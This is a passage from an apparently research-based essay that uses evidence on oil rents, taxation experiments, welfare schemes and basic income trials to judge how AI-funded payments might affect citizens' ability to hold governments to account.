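*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, uses data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate the effect of resource income separately for democracies and autocracies. It models the chance that a country is a democracy in a given year, and lets the effect of resource income depend on whether the country was a democracy the year before. It does not use fixed effects because they would have excluded the half of the countries that were democracies or autocracies throughout.

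In autocracies, resource income clearly reduced the chance of democracy. If an autocracy had a 5% chance of being a democracy the next year, doubling its resource income from 5% to 10% of GDP would lower that chance to 3.8%. A smaller but permanent increase, from 5% to 6.25% of GDP, would reduce a 5% chance to 3.4% after ten years. In democracies, the estimated effects on survival were small and not statistically significant.

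Norway is the standard example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. Norwegian men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913 when oil companies found the first large field in 1969. By then voters, courts and newspapers could check what the government did with the money. Wiens and colleagues give the same explanation for Canada, Britain and the United States. In their view, oil money prevents people from winning control over their government, but it doesn't remove control they already have.

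But there is little evidence about democracies that depend heavily on rents. Wiens and colleagues put Norway in their low-dependence group, where resource income averages between 3% and 8% of GDP. Their high-dependence group contains only autocracies, so their estimate for a highly dependent democracy is mostly a projection from democracies that depended much less on oil. Norwegians also continued to work and pay taxes, so they kept the leverage they had before the oil.

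Lall disputes the finding itself. After filling the gaps in the data, he found that oil made democracies more likely to fail after 1980, though possibly only poor ones. He also re-ran the analysis in Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, which had found this effect in democracies with incomes below $5,000 per person but no significant effect above that. This is only weak reassurance for rich countries, because the estimated effect was about the same size in both groups. It was far less certain in the richer group, presumably because so few rich democracies have ever failed.

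Venezuela offers evidence for both sides of the argument about whether oil harms democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, notes that oil revenue arguably financed the country's democracy. Elected governments ruled for four decades from 1958, while much of Latin America was under military rule. After 1999, Hugo Chávez and his successor used the same revenue to win support and dismantled most of the checks on their power. Smith and Waldner also mention Indonesia and Mexico, two major oil producers that became democracies at the end of the twentieth century after long periods of authoritarian rule. Oil seems to make democracy less likely, but many oil-producing countries have been democratic anyway.

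### What carries over to AI

The evidence is strongest for people who already live under an autocracy. The record of oil since 1980 suggests that they would be less likely to gain the right to replace their government if it could tax or own a large AI sector. The record is more encouraging for people in democracies, but less applicable to the situation they would be in.

#### Who captures the rent

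Private companies collect most of the income from AI today, much as foreign companies did from oil before the 1970s. In those years, oil producers became democratic as often as other countries. That doesn't justify leaving the money with AI companies, because people who had lost their wages would still need an income. But Andersen and Ross blame the harm to democracy since 1980 on oil rents moving to the state, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' warning about taxing AI companies to pay everyone.

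How the state collects the money could matter as much as whether it does. Andersen and Ross describe rulers who used national oil companies to hand out favours and keep the transactions secret. They also cite Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who argue that oil does harm only where the government dominates the industry. A ruler would have fewer chances to hand out favours or hide transactions if a published tax on private AI companies funded fixed payments to everyone than if the state owned an AI company with secret accounts. Alaska and Norway, which put oil money into public funds, offer models for this.

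#### Whether democracy came first

Most rich countries would begin to collect AI rents as Norway began to collect oil rents, with elections, courts and a free press already in place. Comparisons with Saudi Arabia often leave out this advantage. But oil replaced only part of the taxes the Norwegian state needed from its citizens, and almost none of the work it needed from them as workers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced most of that work too, a democracy would have to rely on its institutions more than Norway ever has.

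#### Whether the rent depends on foreign buyers

In Beblawi's definition, the rent comes from abroad, so a ruler can let the rest of the economy decay and still get paid. The United States would collect much of its AI rent from domestic companies and households, and would lose some of it if the economy collapsed. That gives the government a reason to keep the economy working, but not necessarily to listen to people who no longer do much of the work.

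Countries without large AI companies would have little rent of their own. They could tax the use of foreign systems or depend on transfers from abroad, so they would be more like Jordan, which receives foreign aid, than Saudi Arabia. Brand's account suggests that Jordanians gained some influence when the outside money shrank. But a government that loses oil income or aid can go back to taxing its workers, and has to offer them something in return, while after full automation it would have few workers to tax.

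#### Whether the state still needs people

Iran before 1979 was one of the clearest cases of a rentier state, and the Shah had spent much of its oil income on the military. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. Soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, which ended the monarchy. The oil industry employed only a small part of the population, but the state depended on those workers. In Venezuela, managers and workers at the state oil company stopped most production for about two months from December 2002 to force Chávez out. He stayed in power with the army's support, dismissed about 18,000 of them and restarted the industry with other people.

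Oil money made the Shah and Chávez less dependent on the public, but they still needed people to pump the oil and keep order. The Shah lost the cooperation of both groups, while Chávez kept the soldiers' support and could replace the oil workers. A ruler whose oilfields, offices and police ran on AI would depend on far fewer people, so the record of oil states probably understates how secure an autocracy could become.

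## Check whether people watch over money they were not taxed for

Part of the rentier argument is that people care less about public money they did not pay in taxes. Researchers have tested this with experiments that keep the amount of public money the same and change only its source. Paying a tax seems to make people somewhat more willing to monitor a government and punish it. But people often care almost as much about other public money once they know how the government spends it, or if they think of part of it as their own.

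### Why paying a tax might make people more watchful

In 2012, investigators in Uganda found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin, 2016) notes that the press reported no protests over the theft, although Ugandans protested against a ban on miniskirts two years later. Also in 2012, the council in the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from the market. Traders who paid fees to the council dumped the rubbish outside city hall, and collection soon resumed. This doesn't prove that paying fees was why the traders protested, because they could also smell the rubbish, while most Ugandans never saw the missing aid.

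One proposed reason people might watch tax money more closely is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Suppose two people each earn 10, and the government has 5 to spend on each but wastes 2. If the 5 came from oil, the untaxed person has 10 in income and 3 in services, and has missed a gain of 2. If the 5 came from a tax, the taxpayer has 5 in income and 3 in services, which is 2 less than they earned. If people mind losses twice as much as missed gains, the same waste bothers the taxpayer twice as much.

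In Martin's model, people punish a government when Δu > c/β, where Δu is how much the waste bothers them, c is the cost of acting, and β is how much satisfaction they get from punishing bad behaviour. If c is 3 and β is 1, the taxpayer (Δu = 4) would act and the untaxed person (Δu = 2) would not.

People may also demand more from money they regard as theirs, even if they have never held it. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this sense of ownership comes before loss aversion, because nobody can feel the loss of something they never thought they owned. Finally, taxes may inform people. A tax bill reminds them that the government has a budget, gives some idea of its size and shows which office to complain to. An oil company, by contrast, can pay a government without anyone else learning the amount.

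If loss aversion is the main explanation, people who live on AI rents and pay no tax will probably always care less about public money. If ownership or information matters more, a government could offset the effect of not taxing people by publishing its accounts and giving each person a recognised share.

### What happens when people pay

Martin tested the effect of a tax in a game in Kampala, Uganda, in 2012. Each of 296 people played a citizen paired with a leader, who divided a fund of 1,000 shillings (about 40 US cents) between the two of them. In one version, the citizen received 1,000 shillings and paid 500 in tax, which the researchers doubled to make the fund. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the researchers supplied the fund. Citizens in both versions therefore had 500 shillings when the leader made the decision. They could then pay 100 shillings to take 400 away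 from the leader, which gained them nothing except satisfaction.

On average, untaxed citizens punished leaders who gave them less than 408 shillings. Taxed citizens demanded about 460, or 13% more. Among men aged 20 or over with recent earnings, who had the most experience of paying tax, those who were taxed demanded 30% more than those who were not (470 shillings compared with 362).

The tax made almost no difference to 18- and 19-year-olds, few of whom had paid tax before. If anything, they demanded more from the untaxed fund than adults did, though the estimate is imprecise. So the tax's small effect on them doesn't mean that a generation without taxes would be indifferent to public money.

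Martin ran another game to test whether people hold tax money to a higher standard even when someone else paid it. An observer who had paid nothing decided whether to punish the leader. The 649 observers were no harsher when the money came from the citizen's tax. So knowing that AI companies had paid a tax probably wouldn't make everyone else more watchful. People do care about theft from taxpayers when they see themselves as taxpayers. In a survey in nine Ugandan districts, Martin showed people pairs of invented officials accused of embezzlement and asked which one they would rather see punished. Respondents chose officials who had stolen citizens' taxes 62% of the time, and officials who had stolen donors' money 42% of the time.

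Martin's citizens paid the tax with money that the researchers had just given them, much as people would if a government paid a basic income and taxed some of it back. In *Accountability and taxation*, Sjursen (2023) used an online game with 739 Americans as citizens to test whether it matters that people have earned the money. Citizens and leaders both sorted pictures for five minutes to earn a wage. The leader then decided how much of a $2 fund to invest for both players and how much to keep. The citizen could pay 5 cents to take 50 cents from the leader.

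The table compares each version with one in which the researchers simply gave the leader the fund. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from the average. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the source of the money had no effect.

| Source of the fund | Effect on willingness to punish | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The players' work, paid straight into the fund | 0.04 | 0.72 |
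| A tax on wages plus a gift of equal size | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| A tax on wages alone | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Sjursen concludes that a tax makes people more demanding when they have both earned the money and held it. The evidence is fairly weak, since even the largest effect narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It also doesn't rule out an effect from taxing money that people were given. When the money was a gift, the tax raised citizens' demands by 4.3% of the fund, not far below the 5.4% in Martin's game. Taxing back part of a basic income might therefore make people a little more watchful, though it would give them no more leverage.

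### What people do once they know how the money is spent

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) compared the effects of tax and information in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia that expected large sums from oil and gas. In the three months before the district's 2010 election, canvassers visited 1,863 adults in 93 villages. They gave half of the adults 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for their time, took back 4,000 as a tax, and showed them a model budget in which taxes provided 40% of the district's revenue. They gave the other half 10,000 rupiah untaxed and showed them a budget in which 80% of the revenue came from oil, gas and the central government.

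Half of each group then learned that the district had spent only about 30% of its money on services and programmes for citizens, whereas people had guessed about 55%. The other half heard unrelated facts about the district. Everyone received a postcard on which they could say they were satisfied with the district government or wanted it to do better.

| | Neither | Tax only | Spending information only | Both |
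|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about how the district spends its money | 73% | 77% | 79% | 85% |
| Share who used the postcard to complain, minus the share who used it to express satisfaction | 71% | 77% | 78% | 75% |

Both the tax and the spending information made people more eager to monitor the budget, and the information had the larger effect. Taxed people were still about six points ahead of untaxed people when both groups knew how the district had spent the money.

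The postcards were a better test of action because people had to walk about ten minutes to post them. The tax didn't change how many people posted one. Without the spending information, taxed people were more likely than untaxed people to use the card to complain, but the information removed that difference. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) concludes that people who had paid nothing cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it.

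Paler found little sign of loss aversion. Taxed people were no more willing than others to gamble for a chance to win 4,000 rupiah, the amount they had just lost. They were slightly more likely to say that the money in the budget belonged to citizens (80% against 77%), but no more likely to think that people could make the district government do what they wanted.

Jonathan Weigel's 2020 study examined a real tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door to register properties and collect a new property tax in neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. In those neighbourhoods, about 12% of owners paid, compared with almost none elsewhere. The share of people there who went to a town hall meeting or handed in an evaluation of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%.

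Few people paid the tax, so loss aversion can't explain much of Weigel's results. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, interpret them as an effect of information, in which the collectors' visits suggested that the government could now afford to provide more, so it was worth turning up to ask. A government funded by AI rents would have no reason to send collectors, though clear public accounts might have a similar effect.

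### Whether people can come to feel that the money is theirs

Some of the strongest evidence against the rentier argument comes from two identical experiments with large representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. In *Taxation without representation* (2017), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave people the chance to sign petitions and donate money to have government spending scrutinised. Roughly half did so, and people were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil money or aid. The same was true of richer, better-educated and taxpaying people. The researchers published this finding in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2019. Martin's result may differ because the citizens in that study had just handed over money, whereas most people rarely have a recent tax payment in mind.

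The *Owning It* experiments, by de la Cuesta and colleagues, tested whether a sense of ownership could make people demand as much from a leader as paying a tax does. In games in Kampala in 2017, with 1,032 people as citizens, paying a tax raised the amount citizens demanded by 0.42 units out of 10. Telling untaxed citizens that half the fund was "the share of the oil money that belongs to you, as the citizen" raised demands by 0.44 units, and a similar message about aid raised them by 0.40. But telling people that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had no effect, so a personal share seems to matter more than a general claim to the nation's wealth.

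Outside the laboratory, the same idea changed feelings more than behaviour. In a survey of 2,514 Ugandans, interviewers told household heads how much oil or aid money the government had received over ten years. They also calculated what each head's village and household would have received from an equal split, and asked how the household would have spent its share. These household heads felt more ownership of the money than people who heard none of this, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

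Participants could then act by directing a donation to an anti-corruption group rather than a health charity, sending a message to a national official, or paying for text messages with more information. On a combined measure of these actions, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, neither distinguishable from zero. People who doubted their political influence seemed to act more, while confident people did not. The researchers had expected the reverse, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers suggest that learning about such large sums may have disheartened people and offset the effect of ownership.

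Politicians can also discourage a sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil". The owners of AI systems could likewise describe a payment as their gift to the public, or they could describe it as the public's share of something built partly from people's writing and work. The experiments suggest that the description could affect how much people expect from the payer, though perhaps not what they do about it.

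People's sense of ownership was harder to change in Peru. In February 2024, Alvarado and colleagues surveyed 1,950 adults in mining districts where local taxes and mining money brought in similar amounts. They told one group that the mining money compensated their community for what others had taken from it, and reminded another group that people like them had paid the local taxes. The tax reminder slightly increased the sense of ownership, but only among people who said they paid at least two kinds of tax. The mining message had no effect. It gave the size of the budget but not each person's share, much like the general statement about oil that failed in Kampala.

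People who felt more ownership of the taxes said they were more interested in monitoring their local government. But they were no more likely to sign a request for a public meeting about the budget or to give up a tenth of their survey fee to send the mayor a message. Among people who had heard nothing about the budget, 67% were willing to sign the request, which was free, but only 11% paid to send the message.

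In their messages, people who thought the budget came from taxes were more likely than those who thought it came from mining to ask for things that would benefit their own family or community rather than the whole district. People who demand more from their government may therefore be asking for favours, which rulers can use to divide them.

### Taxes that people don't notice

People living on a basic income would probably still pay value-added tax (VAT), which sellers include in their prices. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that such taxes do little to make people watchful, because shoppers get used to the price and forget that part of it goes to the government. In another set of games in Uganda, a clearly visible sales tax made citizens more willing to punish leaders, as a direct tax did. Hiding the sales tax significantly weakened this effect,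 and citizens felt less loss and less ownership.

Data on 195 countries from 1980 to 2018 fit this account. Greater reliance on direct taxes went with better accountability, which the researchers measured mainly by corruption, while reliance on indirect taxes made little difference. Comparisons between countries face the same objections as the research on oil, so the games are better evidence.

Many people already pay only or mostly taxes of this kind. The same paper cites estimates that 44% of Americans and 43% of British people pay no income tax, and only 7.5% of the Ugandans in its survey said they paid any. Moving to an economy where most people pay no income tax would therefore be less abrupt than it sounds, although many of those who pay none today do pay other direct taxes or live with someone who pays income tax.

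A government can also choose to make its taxes less noticeable. Until 2006, Uganda had a graduated tax on all adult men, who could go to jail for not paying it. The government abolished the tax after the opposition campaigned against it. Martin reports that many local observers think Ugandans have since become less engaged with their government. A government with large AI revenues could abolish every visible tax at little cost, and most people would welcome the change.

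### When people want to punish a government

In the games, a citizen could punish the leader by paying a small sum, and the leader always lost a larger one. The citizen did not have to persuade anyone else to join in and faced no risk of arrest. Real publics have to act together, and they need a way to make the government lose something. The experiments deliberately excluded bargaining over tax, so they measure whether people want to hold a government to account, not whether they can.

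The games provide little evidence that taxation alone makes leaders behave better. Neither Martin nor Sjursen found that leaders were significantly more generous with tax money than with money from the researchers. But these leaders had no particular reason to expect taxed citizens to treat them more harshly, so a government that had learned to fear its taxpayers might behave differently.

Sjursen cites studies of real local governments by Luis Martínez on Colombia and Lucie Gadenne on Brazil, which found that extra tax revenue improved public services much more than extra oil money or grants did. Taxpayers may have put more pressure on officials, or tax revenue may have been steadier and easier to plan with. Alvarado and colleagues point out that this kind of research can't tell such explanations apart. The source of the money could still matter a good deal for what governments do, even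 if it matters less for what people want than the rentier argument suggests.

Anyone judging a fund that pays people from AI revenue can first ask a sample of households how much the fund took in last year and how much of that was theirs. In a national survey of 1,200 Peruvians in 2019, more than 60% couldn't place their local budget in one of four broad ranges. If most people can answer, the next check is how many made some sacrifice to complain the last time auditors found money missing, and whether any official lost a job or had to repay the money. After Uganda's aid scandal, foreign donors withheld $300 million, almost 7% of the national budget, but Ugandans who lived on public services had no payment of their own to withhold.

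## Separate benefits that quieten people from benefits that free them to act

A payment that people live on can make them less willing to oppose whoever pays it, because they are grateful, comfortable or afraid of losing it. The same payment could let them strike, sue or speak out without going hungry. Which effect is stronger seems to depend a lot on the rules that come with the money.

### Bismarck's insurance and the socialist vote

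Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, tried to stop the socialist movement first by suppressing it and then by giving workers benefits. From 1878 his government outlawed most activities of the socialist party and the trade unions, and it closed more than 200 associations and 400 publications within a year (Kersting 2025, *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*). In 1883 parliament passed compulsory health insurance for industrial workers, and it added accident insurance a year later and pensions in 1889. A sick worker got at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks, as well as a doctor and medicine. Bismarck hoped to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed".

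The ban still let socialists stand for the national parliament as individuals. GHDI's *Election Results in Overview*, from an archive of German historical documents, lists 437,000 votes for them in 1878, or 7.6%. Their share fell to 6.1% in 1881, then rose at every election through 1890. That year they won 1.43 million votes, or 19.7%, more than any other party, and Bismarck lost office.

German industry was also creating more of the workers who voted socialist, so the rise doesn't show that the insurance helped the party. Kersting separates the two effects by using differences in earlier coverage. About 35% of industrial workers already had health insurance through miners' guilds, employers or craft funds, so the new law changed more in some places than in others. Kersting compares 229 Prussian constituencies over seven elections, allowing for how many workers lived in each. For every extra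 percentage point of the population that gained insurance, the socialist share of the vote rose by about 0.8 points. The parties that backed Bismarck probably lost votes.

The gains began at the 1884 election, before the insurance started, so voters were at first responding to the law rather than to the experience of being looked after. The method also can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, so nobody knows how the socialists would have done without the reform.

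Kersting thinks the socialists got the credit for the law. Bismarck had told parliament that even this modest progress would not exist if people weren't afraid of social democracy, and the socialists quoted him in their campaigns. The law also gave them a legal way to organise, because workers could join mutual funds they ran themselves. The party held more than 1,000 events to recruit members. About 800,000 workers belonged to such funds in 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured, although employers paid nothing towards them. By 1914, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008), tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in insurance funds, labour courts and similar bodies.

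A man who lived on poor relief couldn't vote, but the law didn't count insurance payments as poor relief. A worker with a broken leg could therefore draw sick pay and still vote against the government that had introduced it.

Bismarck's insurance may have changed what workers wanted from the state without making them less able to demand it. Historians who consider it a success for him point out that the socialists became less revolutionary and supported the war in 1914. But a party that chooses reform over revolution can still contest a government, and more than a third of voters supported the socialists in 1912.

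### Whether relief follows unrest

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder, and cut it back once order returns. In quiet times, they wrote, relief is so meagre and degrading that people will take almost any job to avoid it. Their main recent example was the US programme of cash aid to poor families with children. The number of families on it more than doubled during the 1960s, with most of the growth after 1964, when riots were spreading through American cities.

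The political scientist Robert Albritton argued in 1979 that changes in federal law explained the growth in welfare rolls better than riots did. The sociologists Larry Isaac and William Kelly replied in 1981 with national evidence that the rolls did grow after riots, though they found much weaker evidence when they compared individual cities. Several historians objected that Piven and Cloward had inferred officials' motives from the effects of their policies and left out charity reformers, budgets and party politics.

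The evidence for the claim about contraction is weaker. American welfare rolls stayed high through the calmer 1970s, although inflation reduced what the payments could buy. Piven and Cloward themselves wrote in 1982 that the old cycle had probably ended, because too many people and organisations now had a stake in the welfare state. Congress replaced the programme in 1996, and the number of families receiving aid fell by more than half in five years, but this contraction came a quarter of a century after the riots.

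Evidence from other countries also supports the first half of the theory better than the second. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen, 2022) studies how governments responded to the Russian Revolution. It judges how credible the threat of revolution was in each country partly by who attended the 1919 meeting of the Communist International, the organisation that Russia's new rulers set up to spread revolution. Countries that faced a greater threat expanded their social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades. People who had lost their leverage to AI might therefore keep an income they had already won.

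### Benefits in autocracies

Political scientists call the exchange of political rights for economic security an "authoritarian bargain". *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef, 2007) models it as a repeated game between a citizen and a ruler who fears an uprising. The ruler chooses what mix of money and rights to offer according to how much he would lose by granting each.

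The Gulf monarchies offered large sums in early 2011, after uprisings had begun to topple Arab presidents. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public-sector pay, unemployment benefits and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic foods for more than a year. Bahrain promised each family about $2,650 on 11 February.

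Mass protests began in Bahrain three days later, and the government crushed them in March with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. In Kuwait, protesters stormed the parliament in November, and the prime minister resigned. Few Saudis joined a day of protest planned for March, but the government had banned demonstrations and put large numbers of police on the streets. The money may have helped keep Saudis from protesting, but nobody can say how much.

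#### Pensions that reward loyalty

Lasting benefits seem to protect rulers better. *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017), by Knutsen and Rasmussen, uses data on 140 countries since the 1880s. It finds that autocracies are as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, though theirs cover fewer people, and that autocracies with pensions are less likely to collapse. Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that soldiers and officials have little reason to trust an autocrat who promises them a good life later on. A pension programme that covers them makes the promise more credible, so they can expect to lose something if the regime falls.

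A secure legal right to a benefit may not be enough to keep recipients independent. An army officer with a guaranteed pension may defend the regime because he trusts the guarantee. Recipients' independence probably depends on whether they expect the benefit to outlast the government that pays it. If they expect the next government to keep paying, they have less reason to protect this one. A new government would also find it harder to abolish a benefit that covers everyone than one reserved for its predecessor's supporters.

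#### Taking away the alternatives

*Coercive Distribution* (Albertus, Fenner and Slater, 2018) describes autocrats who give out benefits before anyone has threatened them, as a way to gain power over people rather than as a concession. The regime first breaks up people's independent sources of income, which also weakens rivals such as large landowners. It then supplies a replacement that it controls, so that people depend on it for their living.

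Mexico's land reform shows how a benefit can quieten people. The party that ruled Mexico from 1929 to 2000 took land from big estates and gave it to peasant communities. Members could farm the land, but until the 1990s they could not legally sell or mortgage it, so they relied on the state for credit. In a 2016 study, Albertus and three other political scientists found that governments distributed more land in election years and in places where rural unrest seemed likely. The peasants were better off than they had been as landless labourers, but they now depended on the ruling party instead of a landowner.

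A government that replaced wages lost to AI would gain the kind of control that Albertus and colleagues describe, even if it introduced the payment out of kindness.

#### China's minimum income scheme

China's Dibao, or Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, pays cash to urban households whose income is below a local line. The rules are public, but neighbourhood committees have a lot of freedom in applying them. *Buying Inertia* (Pan, 2015) combines several interviews into an example of one poor family that could be approved or refused. A committee that wants to refuse can treat a television as proof of hidden income, count help from relatives against the family, or leave the family to collect official stamps without help. If the committee thinks the family might cause trouble, it can help with the paperwork and advise them to move the television elsewhere.

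To know who might cause trouble, the committee depends on block captains, mostly retired women who keep an eye on their neighbours. Pan surveyed 97 neighbourhoods in four cities in 2013. Where residents knew their block captain well, there was an estimated 43% chance that some Dibao recipients were former prisoners, compared with 14% elsewhere. The estimated chance that some recipients were disabled was somewhat lower in these closely watched neighbourhoods (80% against 97%).

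Pan used former prisoners as a stand-in for people officials expected to protest, since China also imprisons people for dissent. The stand-in is imperfect because most committees that named a crime named drug use. The sample was also small, as only 12 of the 78 neighbourhoods with usable answers reported any former prisoners on Dibao.

The payments also make it easier for officials to watch people. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a later book chapter by Pan, describes how Dibao brings recipients into regular contact with officials and puts them under an obligation. This may not have reduced protest on average among the people officials targeted, but it did deter particular activities when officials monitored someone closely.

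Other residents resented the targeting. Where former prisoners received Dibao, 55% of committees named complaints as a major problem, compared with 20% elsewhere. *Triggering Backlash*, another chapter by Pan, finds more welfare protests in cities that gave more of the money to targeted people. Recipients also learned that they could get money by causing trouble. In one county in Jiangxi province, a group of veterans petitioned together in 2006 and received 100 yuan a month each. They petitioned again the next year, and the county doubled the payment and promised annual increases of 15%. By 2010, thousands of veterans were protesting in the provincial capital.

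Even under an autocracy, people on benefits can have some leverage. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2014) tested this by posting requests for help to the governments of 2,103 Chinese counties. About a third answered an ordinary request, and they were more likely to answer one that threatened collective action. But these governments were worried about disorder, and Xu (2020) argues that digital surveillance already lets autocrats replace broad benefits with cheaper, targeted repression.

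### Income as the power to refuse

Supporters of a basic income expect a secure payment to have the opposite effect. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that people are free only if they have the means, as well as the legal right, to do what they might want to do. An unconditional income would let them turn down a bad job. Karl Widerquist, another philosopher, built a theory of freedom on this idea in 2013. He argued that people who own nothing must serve property owners to survive, so their agreement to work isn't really voluntary. People have "the power to say no" only if they can live decently without anyone's permission.

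A basic income could let workers strike for longer. Suppose a worker spends $1,500 a month and has savings of $1,000. Without wages, the savings last about three weeks. A basic income of $1,000 a month would stretch them to two months, so the employer would have to reckon with a much longer strike. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright compared a basic income to a permanent strike fund for this reason.

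American law treats food aid in the opposite way. In 1981 Congress decided that a household member's strike could not make the household eligible for food stamps or entitle it to more of them. Unions challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1988. A single condition can determine whether a benefit strengthens workers against their employers.

Widerquist's argument is about refusing employers, and it assumes that someone other than the employer pays the income. People without jobs may instead need to refuse the payer. His requirement would then have to prevent the payer from stopping the income when people use it to oppose the payer's decisions. The law could guarantee this through the way the payment is designed.

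A basic income would still give people time to read accounts, attend hearings and organise. Researchers can test whether they would use it this way.

### What happened when people got the money

The largest American trial of cash payments gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. A non-profit organisation provided the money. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and co-authors, finds no effect on voting, other political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that gap from the money alone.

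Interviews gave some idea of why. Nearly all recipients said the payments had made no difference to their political activity, according to *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the trial. People in both groups who avoided politics blamed anger and division, a feeling that politics was useless, or a lack of knowledge and energy. Those who had become more active often gave reasons unrelated to the money, such as a friend taking them to a political event.

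Recipients did feel slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood think better of whoever is in office. This small effect isn't much of a threat to democracy, but it suggests that an incumbent could benefit a little from a payment even if nobody credited the government with it.

The trial offers some evidence that a guaranteed income gives people the power to refuse work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) finds that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Some may have turned down jobs they disliked, while others may have wanted more time at home.

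Three years may be too short for political habits to change. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared out casino profits since the 1990s, paying every enrolled member the same amount regardless of income or work. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) used these payments to study whether parents, and later their grown children, voted in US elections. A later version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), reports that the money had no effect on the parents, but that children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults. Extra income in childhood may have improved their schooling and family life, which would help people who grew up on a basic income but not those who first received it at 40.

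Neither study shows what people do when they have a grievance against the payer. The American recipients could not vote the non-profit out of office, and the Cherokee study looked at US elections, not those of the tribe, which makes the payments. Recipients in both studies could also still work. The results are therefore fair evidence that cash alone doesn't make people politically passive, but almost no evidence about people who depend on the institution they want to contest.

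#### Whether recipients reward the government

In 1997 Mexico began Progresa, a large programme that paid poor mothers whose children went to school and had health checks. The government chose families by a central formula and phased the programme in at random across about 500 villages, so some had received it for much longer than others by the presidential election of 2000. The political scientist Ana De La O reported in 2013 that turnout was 7% higher in the villages that joined early and the ruling party's vote share was 9% higher.

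When Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera re-examined this result in 2020 with corrected data and a better method, they found no effect on support for the ruling party. They also found none in a large randomised experiment with a Mexican health insurance programme. They concluded that voters don't reward incumbents for rule-based benefits, which officials must give to everyone who meets set criteria. Many studies show, however, that voters do reward discretionary spending.

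A study of Uruguay suggests that this conclusion is too general. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared households just above and just below the poverty score that qualified people for a cash payment between 2005 and 2007. Those who got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. Officials had little discretion because eligibility depended on the score, but a new government had introduced the programme as soon as it took office, so people had good reason to thank it.

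Gratitude of this kind isn't necessarily a problem, because voters in a democracy are entitled to support a government that has made them better off. They are less able to contest the government when they want to vote against it but fear losing their payments.

### Five features to check

The evidence is most direct for discretion. Pan's interviews show officials bending the same rules in both directions, and the Mexican experiments suggest that removing officials' discretion also removes most of the electoral reward. But organised people can also exploit discretion. In New York in the late 1960s, officials could award special grants for furniture and clothing, and welfare recipients occupied offices until they got them. The state replaced the grants with a flat payment in 1968, and the movement lost its best means of recruiting members. A rule-based benefit protects individuals from favouritism,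 but it may give them fewer occasions to act together.

There is strong evidence of what the conditions attached to benefits did, but weaker evidence of how people responded. German men on poor relief lost the vote, and American strikers could not turn to food stamps. We can reasonably infer that such rules discouraged some people from claiming relief or striking, but these cases don't measure how many. Conditions unrelated to politics can also matter if officials check them selectively, since almost everyone breaks some rule eventually.

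The loss of other livelihoods may be the most important feature for a society that lives on AI rents, but the evidence for it is only historical. Albertus and colleagues rely on case studies and comparisons between countries. No trial has removed people's other income, and no ethical trial could. One can at least ask how long a typical household could manage if the payment stopped. Someone with a garden, savings or a working relative could manage longer than someone who has only the payment.

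Data collected by the payer made targeting easier in China, and Pan found the same pattern across neighbourhoods in different cities. The survey can't prove that committees targeted residents because they knew more about them, and the committees relied on gossip that block captains took years to gather. An AI system that handled a household's payments, messages and medical records could supply far more without that effort. To pay everyone the same amount, a payer needs little more than proof that each recipient is alive and hasn't already been paid. If the people running a basic income scheme ask for more, such as spending records, they should have to explain why.

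What people can do with the time and security an income gives them probably depends on whether they can legally organise. The evidence comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways. German socialists had elections and worker-run insurance funds to fall back on when the government banned their associations, whereas Bahrain's protesters faced troops. The insurance funds are the more useful precedent because they let recipients help run the benefit. For a payment funded by AI, one could check whether recipients have an independent association, whether it has seats on the body that runs the fund, and whether anyone has lost money after joining the association.

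## Check who controls what people learn from AI systems

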